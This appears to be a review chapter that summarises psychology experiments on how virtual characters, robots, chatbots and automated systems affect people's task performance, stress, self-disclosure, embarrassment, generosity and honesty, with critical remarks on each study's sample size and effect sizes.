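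*Social Facilitation Effects of Virtual Humans* (Park and Catrambone, 2007) found something quite different. Its 108 students worked alone, near a person, and near a computer-generated head on a second monitor about a metre away. The head blinked and seemed to breathe, and it faced the task rather than the student. The researchers described it as an artificial intelligence that would analyse events on the screen to find mistakes in the tasks, not to learn how the student did them.

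The students solved anagrams, mazes and arithmetic problems. On all three, they were faster on easy problems and slower on hard ones when the head was present. The real person had the same effect, but it was larger on easy anagrams, easy mazes and hard arithmetic. Some of the evidence is thin. For example, the slowing on hard mazes is significant only in a test for change in one direction. But of the 13 experiments in the review by Sterna and colleagues, this was the only one to find both faster work on easy problems and slower work on hard ones.

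The result seems to count against evaluation apprehension, since participants were told that the observer was neither human nor interested in them. They may not have believed this or found it reassuring, because a system that analyses everything on the screen to find the researchers' mistakes would also register the participants' own. Park and Catrambone did not design the experiment to choose between the theories. Baldwin and colleagues (2015) also told participants that a virtual observer was not interested in their performance, and found no effect in three experiments. Sterna and colleagues doubt that this assurance worked, because the observer kept its attention on the participant.

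Zanbaka and colleagues (2007) compared virtual and human observers. They asked 85 students to judge whether equations were correct while alone, in front of a real person, or in front of a virtual woman who appeared in a headset or as a projection. She yawned, coughed and looked around at random, and the students knew that a computer controlled her. Every kind of observer made students worse at hard problems, and the researchers found no difference between kinds. But with about 21 students in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about d = 0.9. The experiment could have missed a real person having a good deal more influence than the virtual woman. A stranger who keeps yawning and coughing is also distracting, whether she is real or virtual.

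Of the 13 experiments that Sterna and colleagues reviewed, three showed only facilitation, four only inhibition, one both and five neither. The average effect was g = 0.18 for facilitation (95% interval −0.28 to 0.64) and −0.18 for inhibition (−0.40 to 0.04). Both intervals include zero and the full range of effects that Bond and Titus found for human observers. The review therefore doesn't establish that virtual observers have an effect, or that they have less effect than human ones.

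The review also lists what participants believed about the observer. At least one half of the effect appeared in all three experiments where they believed a live person was behind the character, and in two of the six where they believed a computer was in control. (Hoyt's experiment counts in both groups.) This fits evaluation apprehension, but two of the three experiments with supposed people were about exercise, and the companion did more than watch. In one of them, women on a rowing machine went further alongside a virtual team-mate. They believed he was a real person on the internet and had called him beforehand to ask him about himself, but software controlled him. Nobody rowed beside an openly artificial team-mate, so we can't tell whether the belief made the difference.

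### A humanoid, a camera and an office fan

*Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality* (Sutskova, Senju and Smith, 2023) is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of an observer's presence from the effect of being monitored. Participants compared patterns of shapes in a virtual room. Some shared the room with a humanoid figure, others with a camera on a tripod, and a third group with only an office fan, though this group had been told that an invisible observer might be monitoring them. Half of the participants believed that the observer was a person, and half that it was an AI. Every so often they received a message that monitoring had started or stopped, and the figure or camera turned towards them or away. The fan made the same movements, to control for the distraction of movement.

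The humanoid made people worse at the task whether they thought a person or an AI controlled it. On hard problems, people with the humanoid got 81% right, compared with 91% for those with the camera and 88% for those with the fan. The camera had no detectable effect compared with the fan, although participants believed somebody or something was looking through it. These results fit the idea that a humanlike body matters in itself, either because it is company or because it is interesting to look at.

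Monitoring had a much smaller effect. When people believed that a human was monitoring them, their accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% and they took 54 milliseconds longer to answer. With an AI monitor, accuracy barely changed (89.5% to 89.2%) and answers took 32 milliseconds longer. These figures do not establish Sutskova and colleagues' conclusion that monitoring by a person affects performance and monitoring by an AI does not. The slowing with the AI monitor was also statistically significant, and a planned test found no reliable difference between human and AI monitors in how monitoring affected hard problems compared with easy ones. The results apply only to people who believed the story about the observer, because the study excluded 19 who did not.

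Nobody in this experiment did better because of an observer. Sutskova and colleagues note that observers in virtual reality usually impair performance without improving it. One possible reason is that people already get most of the easy problems right (about 94% here), which leaves little room to improve.

### Robots

A robot shares a room with the performer and can move towards them, so on Zajonc's account it should have more influence than a head on a screen. In *Social facilitation with social robots?*, Riether, Hegel and colleagues (2012) gave 106 people easy and complex mental and movement tasks to do alone, with a person present or with a robot present. Both the person and the robot produced the expected pattern of facilitation and inhibition. The experiment had about 35 people in each group, more than most of those with virtual characters. However, it compared each observer with being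 alone, so it did not test whether the robot had as much influence as the person.

Spatola and colleagues (2018) found that a robot's behaviour before a task can affect people's performance. Participants did the Stroop task in the presence of a humanoid robot that had just been either pleasant or unpleasant to them. Those with the unpleasant robot did better than people who worked alone, but those with the pleasant robot did not. The obvious explanation is that people monitor something that might be hostile, and the strain narrows their attention to the ink colour. But a rude robot also seems to have a low opinion of people, so evaluation apprehension could be involved too.

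Kühne, Bildik and colleagues also varied how people dealt with the robot in *Social inhibition mechanisms in Human-Robot Interaction*, an undated conference poster. Seventy-five people did easy and difficult sums after different kinds of contact with NAO, a small humanoid robot. One brief encounter before the task slowed people down. Those who talked to the robot again during a break, or who touched it as well as talking to it, got more of the difficult sums right than those who had no interaction with it. Only about 15 people had each kind of contact, and most of these differences were not statistically reliable, so the results are tentative and need further testing.

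Working with a robot does not necessarily reduce evaluation apprehension. In *Brainstorming With a Social Robot Facilitator* (Geerts, de Wit and de Rooij, 2021), 54 people brainstormed with either a human facilitator or a robot secretly operated by a person. The researchers expected people to feel less apprehensive with the robot and therefore produce more ideas. People who felt more apprehensive did produce fewer ideas, but the robot changed neither the number of ideas nor the role of apprehension. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

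### When the effect wears off

In *Social interaction in augmented reality* (Miller, Jun and colleagues, 2019), participants solved anagrams in four three-minute rounds. In two of the rounds, a virtual person called Chris observed them. Their headsets made him appear to sit on a real chair in the room. The researchers did not tell participants whether a person or a computer controlled him.

In the first round, people with Chris solved 8.8 easy anagrams on average, and people without him solved 6.8. With hard anagrams, people with Chris solved 2.5 and people without him solved 4.2. These differences are large (d = 0.96 and 0.81), well above what Bond and Titus found with real people. Across all four rounds combined, there was no effect. In the last two rounds, people solved slightly fewer easy anagrams with Chris than without him.

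Miller and colleagues suggest that people got used to Chris, or that he was not lifelike enough to keep their attention, since he did little except sit there. The first-round result may also have been partly due to chance, because each group had only 13 or 14 people. People do not always get used to an observer, as the students in Park and Catrambone's experiment worked through several blocks of problems and still showed both halves of the effect.

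How real an observer seems may matter more than whether it is present. In *Moderators of Social Facilitation Effect in Virtual Reality*, Strojny, Dużmańska-Misiarczyk and colleagues (2020) had firefighters treat the victims of a virtual car accident. For some of the firefighters, the scene included 18 bystanders who followed them with their eyes and in some cases filmed them on their phones. The bystanders made no overall difference to performance, and 5 of the 22 firefighters in that group did not remember seeing any. Their effect depended on how realistic the firefighters found the virtual people. Strojny and colleagues take this as evidence against divided attention as the explanation for audience effects, because the distraction of a crowd was not enough to change performance.

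That argument is incomplete, because the firefighters who failed to notice the bystanders can hardly have been distracted by them. The firefighters also rated realism after the task, so changes in their performance may have affected their ratings.

Darfler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about attention. They gave 21 people visual memory tasks in a virtual classroom, with or without a motionless figure beside the screen, and did not explain why the figure was there. People answered more slowly with the figure present but were no less accurate, and their brain activity changed in regions that the researchers associate with attention. It is hard to see how a motionless figure could evaluate anyone, but its mere presence could explain the slower responses about as well as divided attention could. The sample was also smaller than the 27 people the researchers had planned for.

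### Stress hormones and virtual judges

A person can do a task as well as usual in front of an observer and still find the experience stressful. Researchers often measure this stress through cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress and that can be detected in saliva. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) combined 208 laboratory studies to find which situations raise it. Cortisol rose most when people could not control the outcome of a task and others could judge them badly for it, while difficulty alone was not enough to raise it.

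Dickerson and colleagues (2008) then separated the effect of being judged from the effect of someone's presence, much as Markus had. Their participants gave a speech in front of an evaluating panel, in the same room as somebody who paid no attention, or alone. Only the panel raised cortisol. So an inattentive person can change how quickly a student takes off a lab coat but does not seem to cause a hormonal stress response. The two findings are compatible, because a small rise in alertness might affect a task that takes seconds without triggering a hormonal response that takes many minutes. The tasks also differed, since most people care more about how they give a speech than how they get dressed.

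The Trier Social Stress Test is the standard way to produce this kind of stress. Participants give a short speech and then do mental arithmetic aloud in front of a panel whose members keep their faces blank and offer no encouragement. Several teams have replaced the panel with virtual characters. A meta-analysis by Helminen and colleagues (2019) found that the virtual test also raises cortisol, though on average somewhat less than the live version does.

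Someone who gives a speech to a virtual panel usually knows that researchers are recording it and can judge it, even if the characters can't. Henchy and Glass's participants likewise reacted to a camera because people could judge the recording. These reactions therefore don't show that people fear the judgment of software. As with the live cameras in the testing booth, a clean test would need participants who believed that only a program would ever process the recording. That is hard to arrange in a laboratory, where participants have generally just met the researcher collecting their data.

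Some experiments have instead varied how the virtual audience behaves. ISPR's *Study finds virtual audiences can trigger real-world stress responses in speakers* (2026) describes a project led by Ralf Schmälzle and Gary Bente at Michigan State University. The researchers programmed virtual audiences to seem either supportive or unsupportive and recorded participants' heart rate, breathing, voice and brain activity as they gave speeches. Both groups faced an audience, so a difference between them could not come from presence alone. It would show that people's bodies respond to signs of disapproval from characters that don't actually disapprove, but would leave open how the same people respond to a machine that gives no sign of approval or disapproval, which is closer to the artificial custodian.

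Park and Catrambone report that, in an earlier experiment by Rickenberg and Reeves (2000), people felt more anxious and performed worse when an animated character monitored their work on a website. The anxiety was strongest in people who tend to think that outside forces control what happens to them. This suggests that an artificial observer can cause unease without a panel or a speech, although anxiety reported on a questionnaire does not establish a rise in cortisol.

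### Which account the machine evidence favours

Evaluation apprehension can't fully explain the changes in performance. People did worse beside a humanoid whether they thought a person or an AI controlled it, and a motionless figure slowed them down even though it had no apparent means of judging them. Evaluation apprehension could explain these results only if people feared the opinion of almost anything with a face. That is possible, and it is close to the idea that people respond to social cues by habit, but it would mean dropping the distinctive claim of the blindfold experiment, that an observer must be able to evaluate people to affect their performance.

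Choosing between mere presence and divided attention is harder. In several experiments, virtual characters made people slower or less accurate and did not help them on any task. Both theories predict improvement on easy tasks, so neither accounts for this. Plain distraction does account for it, without any role for arousal, because a moving face beside the task takes up attention and people get less done. Distraction would also explain why a humanoid impaired performance more than a camera did, and why Chris stopped having an effect once people had seen him sit still for a few minutes. But it can't explain why people solved easy problems faster beside Park and Catrambone's virtual head, or why Riether's robot helped with easy tasks. Those two results are the best evidence that machines can produce a true audience effect, but they don't show whether unpredictability or conflicting attention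 caused it.

On balance the evidence leans only slightly towards attention, and a single large experiment could reverse it.

For stress, by contrast, the evidence points to evaluation. That evidence is fairly strong for human observers, but studies of machines have not yet separated the machine's effect from that of the researchers running the tests. If the finding does extend to machines, a custodian would need different design choices to protect people's concentration and to protect them from stress. Leaving out the humanlike body would probably be the most effective way to protect concentration, at least at first. To protect people from stress, the custodian would have to convince them that neither it nor anybody behind it was judging how they were doing.

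## Disclosure and embarrassment when the listener is a machine

If judgment makes an audience stressful, it should also make people careful about what they say. People hide things from doctors and friends because they expect the listener to think worse of them, so they should hide less from a machine they believe can't judge them. Of the claims that a machine observer removes a harm, the claim that people disclose more to it has the best evidence. The usual explanation is that people think a machine is less able to judge, so they feel less fear of negative evaluation (the worry that others will think badly of them, which psychologists measure with a standard questionnaire) and therefore censor themselves less.

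There is good evidence that people expect AI systems to be less capable than humans of judging them negatively. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 199 American adults to rate this capability on a scale from 1 to 7. Humans averaged 6.2 and AI averaged 3.8. The gap is large, but 3.8 is close to the middle of the scale, so people do not rule out that an AI could judge them.

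Most of the evidence for the rest of the chain concerns disclosure, where people choose what to tell. An artificial custodian would also see things people had not chosen to tell it. Someone who is happy to tell a machine about a bad habit might still mind if it saw him indulging in it.

### An interviewer who might be a puppet

The best-known test of whether a machine reduces the fear of judgment is *It's Only a Computer* (2014). Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults to talk to Ellie, a virtual woman on a screen who interviews people about their health. She began with easy questions, such as where they came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with what they were most proud of. According to Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, she also asked about something they felt guilty for and a memory they wished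 they could erase. She nodded as they talked and said she was sorry to hear bad news.

The researchers told some participants that Ellie was an artificial intelligence that chose her own replies. They told the others that she was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them and would choose what she said. They told both groups that they would stay anonymous and that no other person would be in the room with them. A person operated Ellie in some interviews and software ran her in others, regardless of what participants had been told, so the researchers could separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of what actually controlled Ellie.

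People who thought Ellie was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who thought a person was operating her (16.5 compared with 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to describe oneself in an unrealistically flattering way (56.3 compared with 59.8). Who really operated Ellie had no detectable effect on either score. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.75 for fear of negative evaluation, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, which is closer to the effect size for impression management.

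Participants filled in those questionnaires after the interview, so the scores do not measure what they did while talking to Ellie. The team's journal article has some evidence about that. Abrams reports that people who thought Ellie was automated showed more intense signs of sadness on their faces in the videos. They also disclosed information more openly, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* The sadness is probably a better sign than the questionnaire scores that they were holding less back, because facial expressions are harder to control than written answers.

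The researchers excluded about 64 participants who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled Ellie. They also excluded 21 whose operators had found out which story they had heard, and 9 for whom the software failed. Excluding people because of what they believed after the interview can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

A bigger problem is that participants in the human condition talked to a virtual woman while a stranger they couldn't see listened from another room, rather than talking to a doctor face to face. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment may therefore show that people dislike a hidden listener, more than that they prefer a machine to a human interviewer. It still suggests that a machine loses some of its advantage when people believe somebody is listening through it.

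Gratch and colleagues think people hold back because they believe somebody is judging their answers at that moment. They cite a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will eventually read the answer. If a delay is enough to make people more honest, a machine listener might have the same effect even when other people can read its logs later.

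### Anonymity, warmth and faces

Talking to a machine can also make people feel anonymous, which may be why they disclose more. The first study in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) analysed 24 members of the US National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Each answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the military's official form, on an anonymous version of it, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form.

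The official form is a special case because its answers go into a service member's health record and can affect future postings and security clearances. In earlier research that Lucas and colleagues cite, service members who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many symptoms as the official form usually records. Those who filled in the official form may have been hiding symptoms because their employer had power over them, regardless of what they expected it to think of them.

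The anonymous form carried no such risk, so there must be another reason participants reported more symptoms to the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, because a form can't nod or ask a follow-up question. However, participants always filled in the anonymous form before the interview, and some may have remembered more symptoms once they began to talk. A second, larger sample showed a similar difference that was not quite statistically significant.

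Neither form involved a human interviewer. Lucas and colleagues mention an experiment that did (Pickard and colleagues, 2016). In it, people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual interviewer than to its human counterpart. But people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily reveal more. Pickard and Roster (2020) compared a human interviewer, a virtual one with a face, and a faceless computer system that asked its questions in a recorded voice. They measured how much people revealed, partly through the ratings of trained judges. People revealed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces, taken together. The experiment detected no difference between the virtual and human interviewers, but with 158 participants across three conditions, it could easily have missed one as large as Ellie produced.

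Pickard and Roster suggest that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure. Other research mostly finds that people disclose less to a machine that is more humanlike or more present. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a study of counselling sessions in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual cue in its interface. In *Effects of Social Presence and Social Role on Help-Seeking and Learning*, Howley, Kanda and colleagues describe an experiment by Powers and colleagues in which people disclosed least to a robot in the same room, more to the same kind of robot on a video screen, and most to a software character.

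The problem with faces may also grow over time. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people gave increasingly flattering answers to a virtual human over repeated conversations, while those who used a text system gave less flattering ones. This matters for a custodian because people would deal with it every day. Rapport therefore has a drawback as well as benefits, since people may want to impress a character they come to know.

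### Robots at the counter and in the classroom

Embarrassment is a narrower test than disclosure, because the person often has nothing to confess and only has to get through an awkward encounter. *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2022) reports five laboratory, field and online studies. People felt less judged by a robot than by a human when, for example, obtaining medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. But they felt more judged by a very humanlike robot than by a machine-like one. Bartneck and colleagues (2010) found that people in a medical setting were less embarrassed with a plain technical box than with a robot.

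SERVSIG's *Can robots be better than humans* (2021) summarises a project on medical receptionists. The researchers interviewed 40 people about robots and embarrassment, then ran two experiments in which participants read about describing a personal problem to a human or a robot receptionist. Participants expected to feel less awkward with the robot. People are often wrong about how they will feel, so these experiments are weaker evidence than encounters with an actual robot would be. They still show why some people might prefer a robot receptionist, which could matter if embarrassment would otherwise keep them away from the clinic.

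Asking for help can be embarrassing too, because it reveals that a person hasn't understood something. Howley and colleagues had 59 students at a Japanese university learn about blood circulation with a robot or human tutor, presented as either a teacher or an assistant. Students could get some of the answers only by asking. Those with the human teacher learned significantly less than the other three groups and asked for somewhat less help, though the difference in asking was only marginal. Students with the human assistant did about as well as those with the robots.

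This fits the idea that students fear a teacher's judgment, but it suggests that a helper's role may matter as much as whether the helper is human. The evidence is thin, since only nine students had the human teacher. The teachers also gave hints while the assistants gave answers, so students may have stopped asking the human teacher because the replies were less useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot teacher gave hints too.

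### Comfort after a rude remark

Raveendhran and Foulk provide the largest body of evidence on the fear of judgment, with six experiments on 3,341 people in total. The first three tested whether people fear negative evaluation less, and therefore feel less distress, when an AI comforts them.

In the first experiment, 600 people imagined that they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived half an hour late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, then described the incident in writing to a listener presented as either a co-worker or an AI system. Both groups heard the same recorded reply. The second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline as a third listener, in case people had worried only about the opinion of someone they would see again at work.

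The third experiment used real conversations. Its 448 participants described a recent bad encounter, such as a quarrel with a colleague or rudeness in a restaurant, and received one message back from either another participant or a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the differences between AI and human support as d, where negative values mean less fear or distress after support from the AI.

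| Outcome | Imagined, co-worker | Imagined, co-worker or stranger | Real exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| Negative mood | −0.28 | −0.23 | No reliable difference |
| Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.30 | No reliable difference |
| Stress | −0.37 | −0.27 | No reliable difference |

In the second experiment, the stranger caused about as much fear as the co-worker, so the difference doesn't depend on having to face the listener again. The effect on fear is consistent across the three experiments and close to the one inferred from Ellie's interviews.

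The effect on wellbeing is less certain, because it disappeared when the exchange was real. Raveendhran and Foulk had predicted only an indirect effect there, since real replies vary in quality. Their analysis found one. People who talked to the AI were less afraid of being judged, and people who were less afraid felt better. But participants rated their fear and their mood at about the same time, so feeling bad may have increased their fear. If the AI helped by reducing fear, something else must have offset that benefit, because the two groups felt equally well.

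People in the real exchanges also had little fear to remove. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear averaged 1.4 with the AI and 1.7 with a person, compared with 3.0 and 3.5 in the first imagined scene. None of the three experiments had a group that received no support, so we can't tell whether the AI comforted people or the human made them feel worse.

The evidence is weakest for self-censorship. Raveendhran and Foulk counted the words for anger, sadness, anxiety and negative emotion in what people wrote in the real exchanges. People who wrote to an AI were less afraid of their reader's opinion than people who wrote to a human, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used these words. A word count can miss self-censorship, though, because someone can leave out the most shameful part of a story and still sound upset about the rest.

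The other three experiments concerned empathy. Participants in the fourth expected much less empathy from AI than from humans (2.8 versus 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). All 499 then talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but half believed it was a trained person at a hotline. Afterwards they rated its empathy on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". The supposed AI averaged 72 and the supposed person 65 (d = 0.28). The gap was similar in the fifth experiment (d = 0.35), where participants also thought support from the supposed AI was more effective (d = 0.33).

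A chatbot can exceed low expectations without being more empathetic than a person. If someone expects it to be useless and finds it fairly kind, it has far exceeded expectations, even if a friend would have been kinder. The advantage would also shrink as people learned what to expect. In the sixth experiment, where the human support giver was real, people did not find the AI significantly more effective than the human. The AI still exceeded their expectations, and this was again associated with better ratings.

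### What machines are missing

Researchers disagree about which missing capacity makes a machine less embarrassing. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters*, which reports the receptionist experiments, attributes the effect partly to people's belief that robots have less agency, which includes the ability to form intentions and opinions. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people believe AI can't feel and so has no social motive to judge them. These explanations correspond roughly to the thinking and feeling sides of mind perception.

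As with the feeling of being watched, greater intelligence should make machines more embarrassing only if they embarrass people less because they seem unable to think. Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that they did not distinguish an AI that can't judge people from one that can but has no wish to. An artificial custodian would be able to judge people but wouldn't. Nearly all the evidence, however, comes from machines that people could plausibly have thought were unable to judge them.

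### When the listener's identity makes no difference, or the machine does worse

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, found no advantage in believing that the listener was a machine. Their 98 participants talked online about either a personal worry or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, people who talked about their worries felt better and more understood than those who discussed their schedules, whether or not they thought the partner was a chatbot. They also disclosed about as much to a partner they thought was a chatbot as to one they thought was a person.

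With only 49 people in each group, the experiment would have missed an effect of d = 0.4 about half the time, so it can't rule out a difference like the one in fear that Raveendhran and Foulk found. But the two teams' results are closer than they look, because in the real exchanges of 2023, people also felt about equally well after talking to a human or an AI. People may fear a machine's judgment less than a person's, yet get about the same relief from talking to either.

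Some newer work with language models goes further and finds that people feel less close or less heard when they know the listener is a machine. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that replies written by AI created more closeness than replies written by people, but only when participants thought the AI replies came from a human. The advantage appeared in conversations about treasured memories and core values, not in small talk, according to The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*. Raveendhran and Foulk cite a similar result from Yin and colleagues (2024), whose participants felt less heard when they learned that a response came from AI, even though the response was identical.

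Another experiment contradicts the interviews with Ellie more directly. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people told a chatbot slightly more when the researchers presented it as human, even if they suspected it was a bot. The results may conflict because Ellie's supposed operator was an extra person listening in, whereas a chatbot presented as human offers somebody to talk to. People may prefer a machine to a human if they care more about avoiding scrutiny than about getting a response from someone.

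### What acceptance is worth

A listener who can't judge may be unable to satisfy that second wish. Suppose the man who sings in his kitchen tells his neighbour that he once stole from an employer, and she goes on inviting him to dinner. She could have decided to avoid him, so her friendliness is some evidence that she has forgiven him. If she stays friendly with 90% of the people she forgives and 30% of those she doesn't, an invitation is three times as likely if she has forgiven him. If he thought the chances of forgiveness were even before, he should now put them at 75%. A chatbot's kindness would give him no reason to move from 50% if it were equally kind whatever he confessed.

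A machine could give him similar information by telling him honestly how most people would react. But then it would be passing on their judgment, and he might begin to fear what it would say. This would still fit the custodian's definition, since the machine could describe other people's opinions without holding one itself, but in practice he might find it hard to tell the difference.

Acceptance can't be valuable only for the information it gives, because people also value love they know is unconditional. A parent who would forgive anything can still be hurt by a child, and forgiving the child takes effort. If this is what makes acceptance valuable, a machine that felt nothing could not offer it, however well it understood what the person had done.

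*Replika in the Metaverse* describes studies in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, valued it for being accepting and non-judgmental. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were deeply emotionally attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient or had rights. They saw the chatbots as adding to human relationships and offering benefits that people don't. So people can care about a listener that doesn't seem capable of condemning anyone, but their caring about it doesn't show that its acceptance relieves shame as a person's would.

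The loss also depends on whom the machine replaces. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) concludes that virtual humans can get socially anxious people to disclose more than human interviewers can. For someone who would otherwise tell nobody, a machine doesn't replace an accepting friend. But if he tells only the machine, he never finds out that a friend would have accepted him, so he has no reason to become less afraid of people. It therefore matters whether confiding in a machine makes people more or less willing to confide in each other, but Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments can't answer this because they measured everything immediately after a single conversation.

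## Reputation, honesty and whether the machine keeps secrets

A machine that doesn't judge people can still do them a lot of harm by passing on what it sees. Suppose the man who sings in his kitchen confesses an old theft to his neighbour. She may think less of him, and she may also tell somebody else. If she keeps quiet, he loses at most her good opinion, but if she tells his employer, he could lose his job even if she has forgiven him. A camera has no opinion of anyone, but its footage can get a thief dismissed by an employer who watches it.

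Telling others what someone did can also do people good. When Anna helps Ben and Ben later helps Anna, biologists call it direct reciprocity, and it needs no witness. In indirect reciprocity, Carl helps Anna because he has heard that she helped Ben, which works only if somebody saw the good deed or talked about it.

A witness who might talk gives people a reason to behave well. Suppose a man finds a wallet with £50 in it, and a reputation as a thief would cost him the equivalent of £400 in lost trust and favours. If his neighbour sees him pick it up and has a one in four chance of talking, keeping the wallet has an expected cost of £100, which is more than the £50 he would gain. If the only witness never talks, that cost is zero. He may still return the wallet because of his conscience, or because he cares what the witness thinks of him. It is difficult for experimenters to find out how much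 good behaviour depends on each of these three motives.

### How much better people behave when others can see them

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with nearly 790,000 participants. It counted behaviour as prosocial if it was meant to benefit others, such as giving money, donating blood or volunteering. The correlation between being observable and behaving prosocially was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.18). For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.28, so the average person who is observed behaves more generously than about 61% of people who are not. Tests found no sign of publication bias.

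The average conceals a lot of variation. From the spread that Bradley and colleagues report, the true correlation in most settings should lie somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. In some settings, then, people probably give less when others can see them, and the team cites field experiments on charitable giving in Morocco as an example. The effect was larger under five conditions:

| Larger effect | Correlation | Smaller effect | Correlation |
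|---|---|---|---|
| Onlookers with no other role in the study | 0.35 | No real observer, only a suggestion of one | 0.10 |
| Choices that affect how others treat the person later in the study | 0.25 | Choices without such consequences | 0.12 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.27 | A single decision | 0.11 |
| Group dilemmas, such as paying into a common pot | 0.25 | Bargaining games, usually between two people | 0.12 |
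| Laboratory | 0.17 | Field or online | 0.08 |

The second condition comes closest to testing whether it matters that an observer might tell others, because participants' choices could change how others responded to them afterwards. The effect was about twice as large in these studies. The results for repeated decisions and group dilemmas also fit the idea that people are building a reputation, since both give them more chances to do so. But when Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant conditions together, only repetition still made a reliable difference. Studies that differ in one of these ways often differ in others too, so the analysis can't establish that later consequences caused the larger effect.

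Onlookers had a larger effect than fellow participants (0.35 compared with 0.15), although only 12 studies used them. Reputation makes this result harder to explain, because onlookers neither took part in the study nor ran it, so they could not reward or punish anyone within it, as fellow participants often could. In one of those studies, the observers stood directly behind people deciding how much to contribute. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such close scrutiny may have an effect of its own. Alternatively, participants may have wondered what would happen if they met the observer again outside the laboratory.

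If close scrutiny alone makes people more generous, a machine that keeps secrets could have as much effect as a neighbour who talks. If people are more generous because they worry about later encounters, a machine that never tells anyone and treats everyone alike should have much less effect. The meta-analysis cannot show which explanation is right, and its categories of observer do not include machines.

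It also reports that the effect was about as large when others saw only a participant's decisions and an identification number (0.17) as when they also learned the participant's name or saw their face (0.17). An identification number lets others recognize a participant from one round of a game to the next, but not outside the laboratory. So people's concern about what others see may not depend much on whether the information can affect their reputation outside the laboratory.

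### Reporting a coin toss to a machine

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) tested whether reporting to a machine instead of a person affects how much people lie for money. In the first of two experiments, 468 people, mostly students in Zurich, tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results over Skype. Each winning toss was worth 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Nobody else could see the coin, so no individual could be caught lying. The researchers also promised not to ask about the results.

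Some participants reported their results by voice to a person, with the video turned off, and others typed them to a person in a chat. A third group filled in an online form, and a fourth called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

The researchers could estimate how much a group lied, but could not identify individual liars. Half of all tosses should win. If people report a share m of their losing tosses as wins, the share of wins they report is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1. A group that reports 60% wins has lied about roughly 20% of its losing tosses.

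| Who or what received the report | Wins reported | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Person, by voice | 54% | 8% |
| Person, by text chat | 56% | 12% |
| Automated system with a recorded voice | 60% | 20% |
| Online form | 62% | 23% |

Cohn and colleagues ran the voice calls and the online form twice, a year apart, and got almost the same results both times, so this is one of the more reliable findings about machine observers. However, people who called the recorded voice claimed only about 1.2 francs more on average than those who called a person in the same wave.

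The recorded voice made little or no difference compared with the form, even though it belonged to the same experimenters who answered the other group's calls. That counts against the idea, also behind the research on eye images, that a humanlike cue is enough to make people behave as if somebody were there. But a recording that asks for "heads" or "tails" is a much weaker cue than a modern chatbot. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes a later experiment by Biener and Waeber that used a chatbot, and people were again more honest with a human.

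The University of Michigan School of Information has summarised the coin-toss result as 9% of people cheating when dealing with a person and 22% when dealing with a machine. Those figures match the shares of losing tosses that were misreported, pooled across conditions, not the shares of people who lied. The number of liars is unknown, because a rate of 20%, for example, could mean that everyone lied about one losing toss in five or that one person in five lied about all of them.

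People seem to have been more honest with a person because they worried about looking dishonest as well as about being dishonest. An honest participant has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins, but 8.4% of those who reported to a person claimed that many, as did 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. In a separate survey, 156 people who imagined taking part also expected to care much less about the impression they made if they reported to the recorded voice.

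But the experimenters knew every participant's name and email address and paid people according to what they reported, so someone who claimed ten wins to a recording could expect a researcher to find out. Using a machine meant only that no person was listening at that moment, yet people lied more. As with the survey answers sealed in an envelope, a delay before anyone saw the answer seems to have made people care less about how they looked, although here it made them less honest instead of more. People might lie even more to a machine that never passed on their answers, but the experiment did not test that.

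In their second experiment, Cohn and colleagues let a new group choose between a call and the online form after an initial round of tosses. About half chose each. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional win they had claimed in the first round. People who intend to cheat apparently expect a machine to make it easier, so a company's automated service may attract a disproportionate share of liars when customers can choose.

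### When the machine can catch a lie

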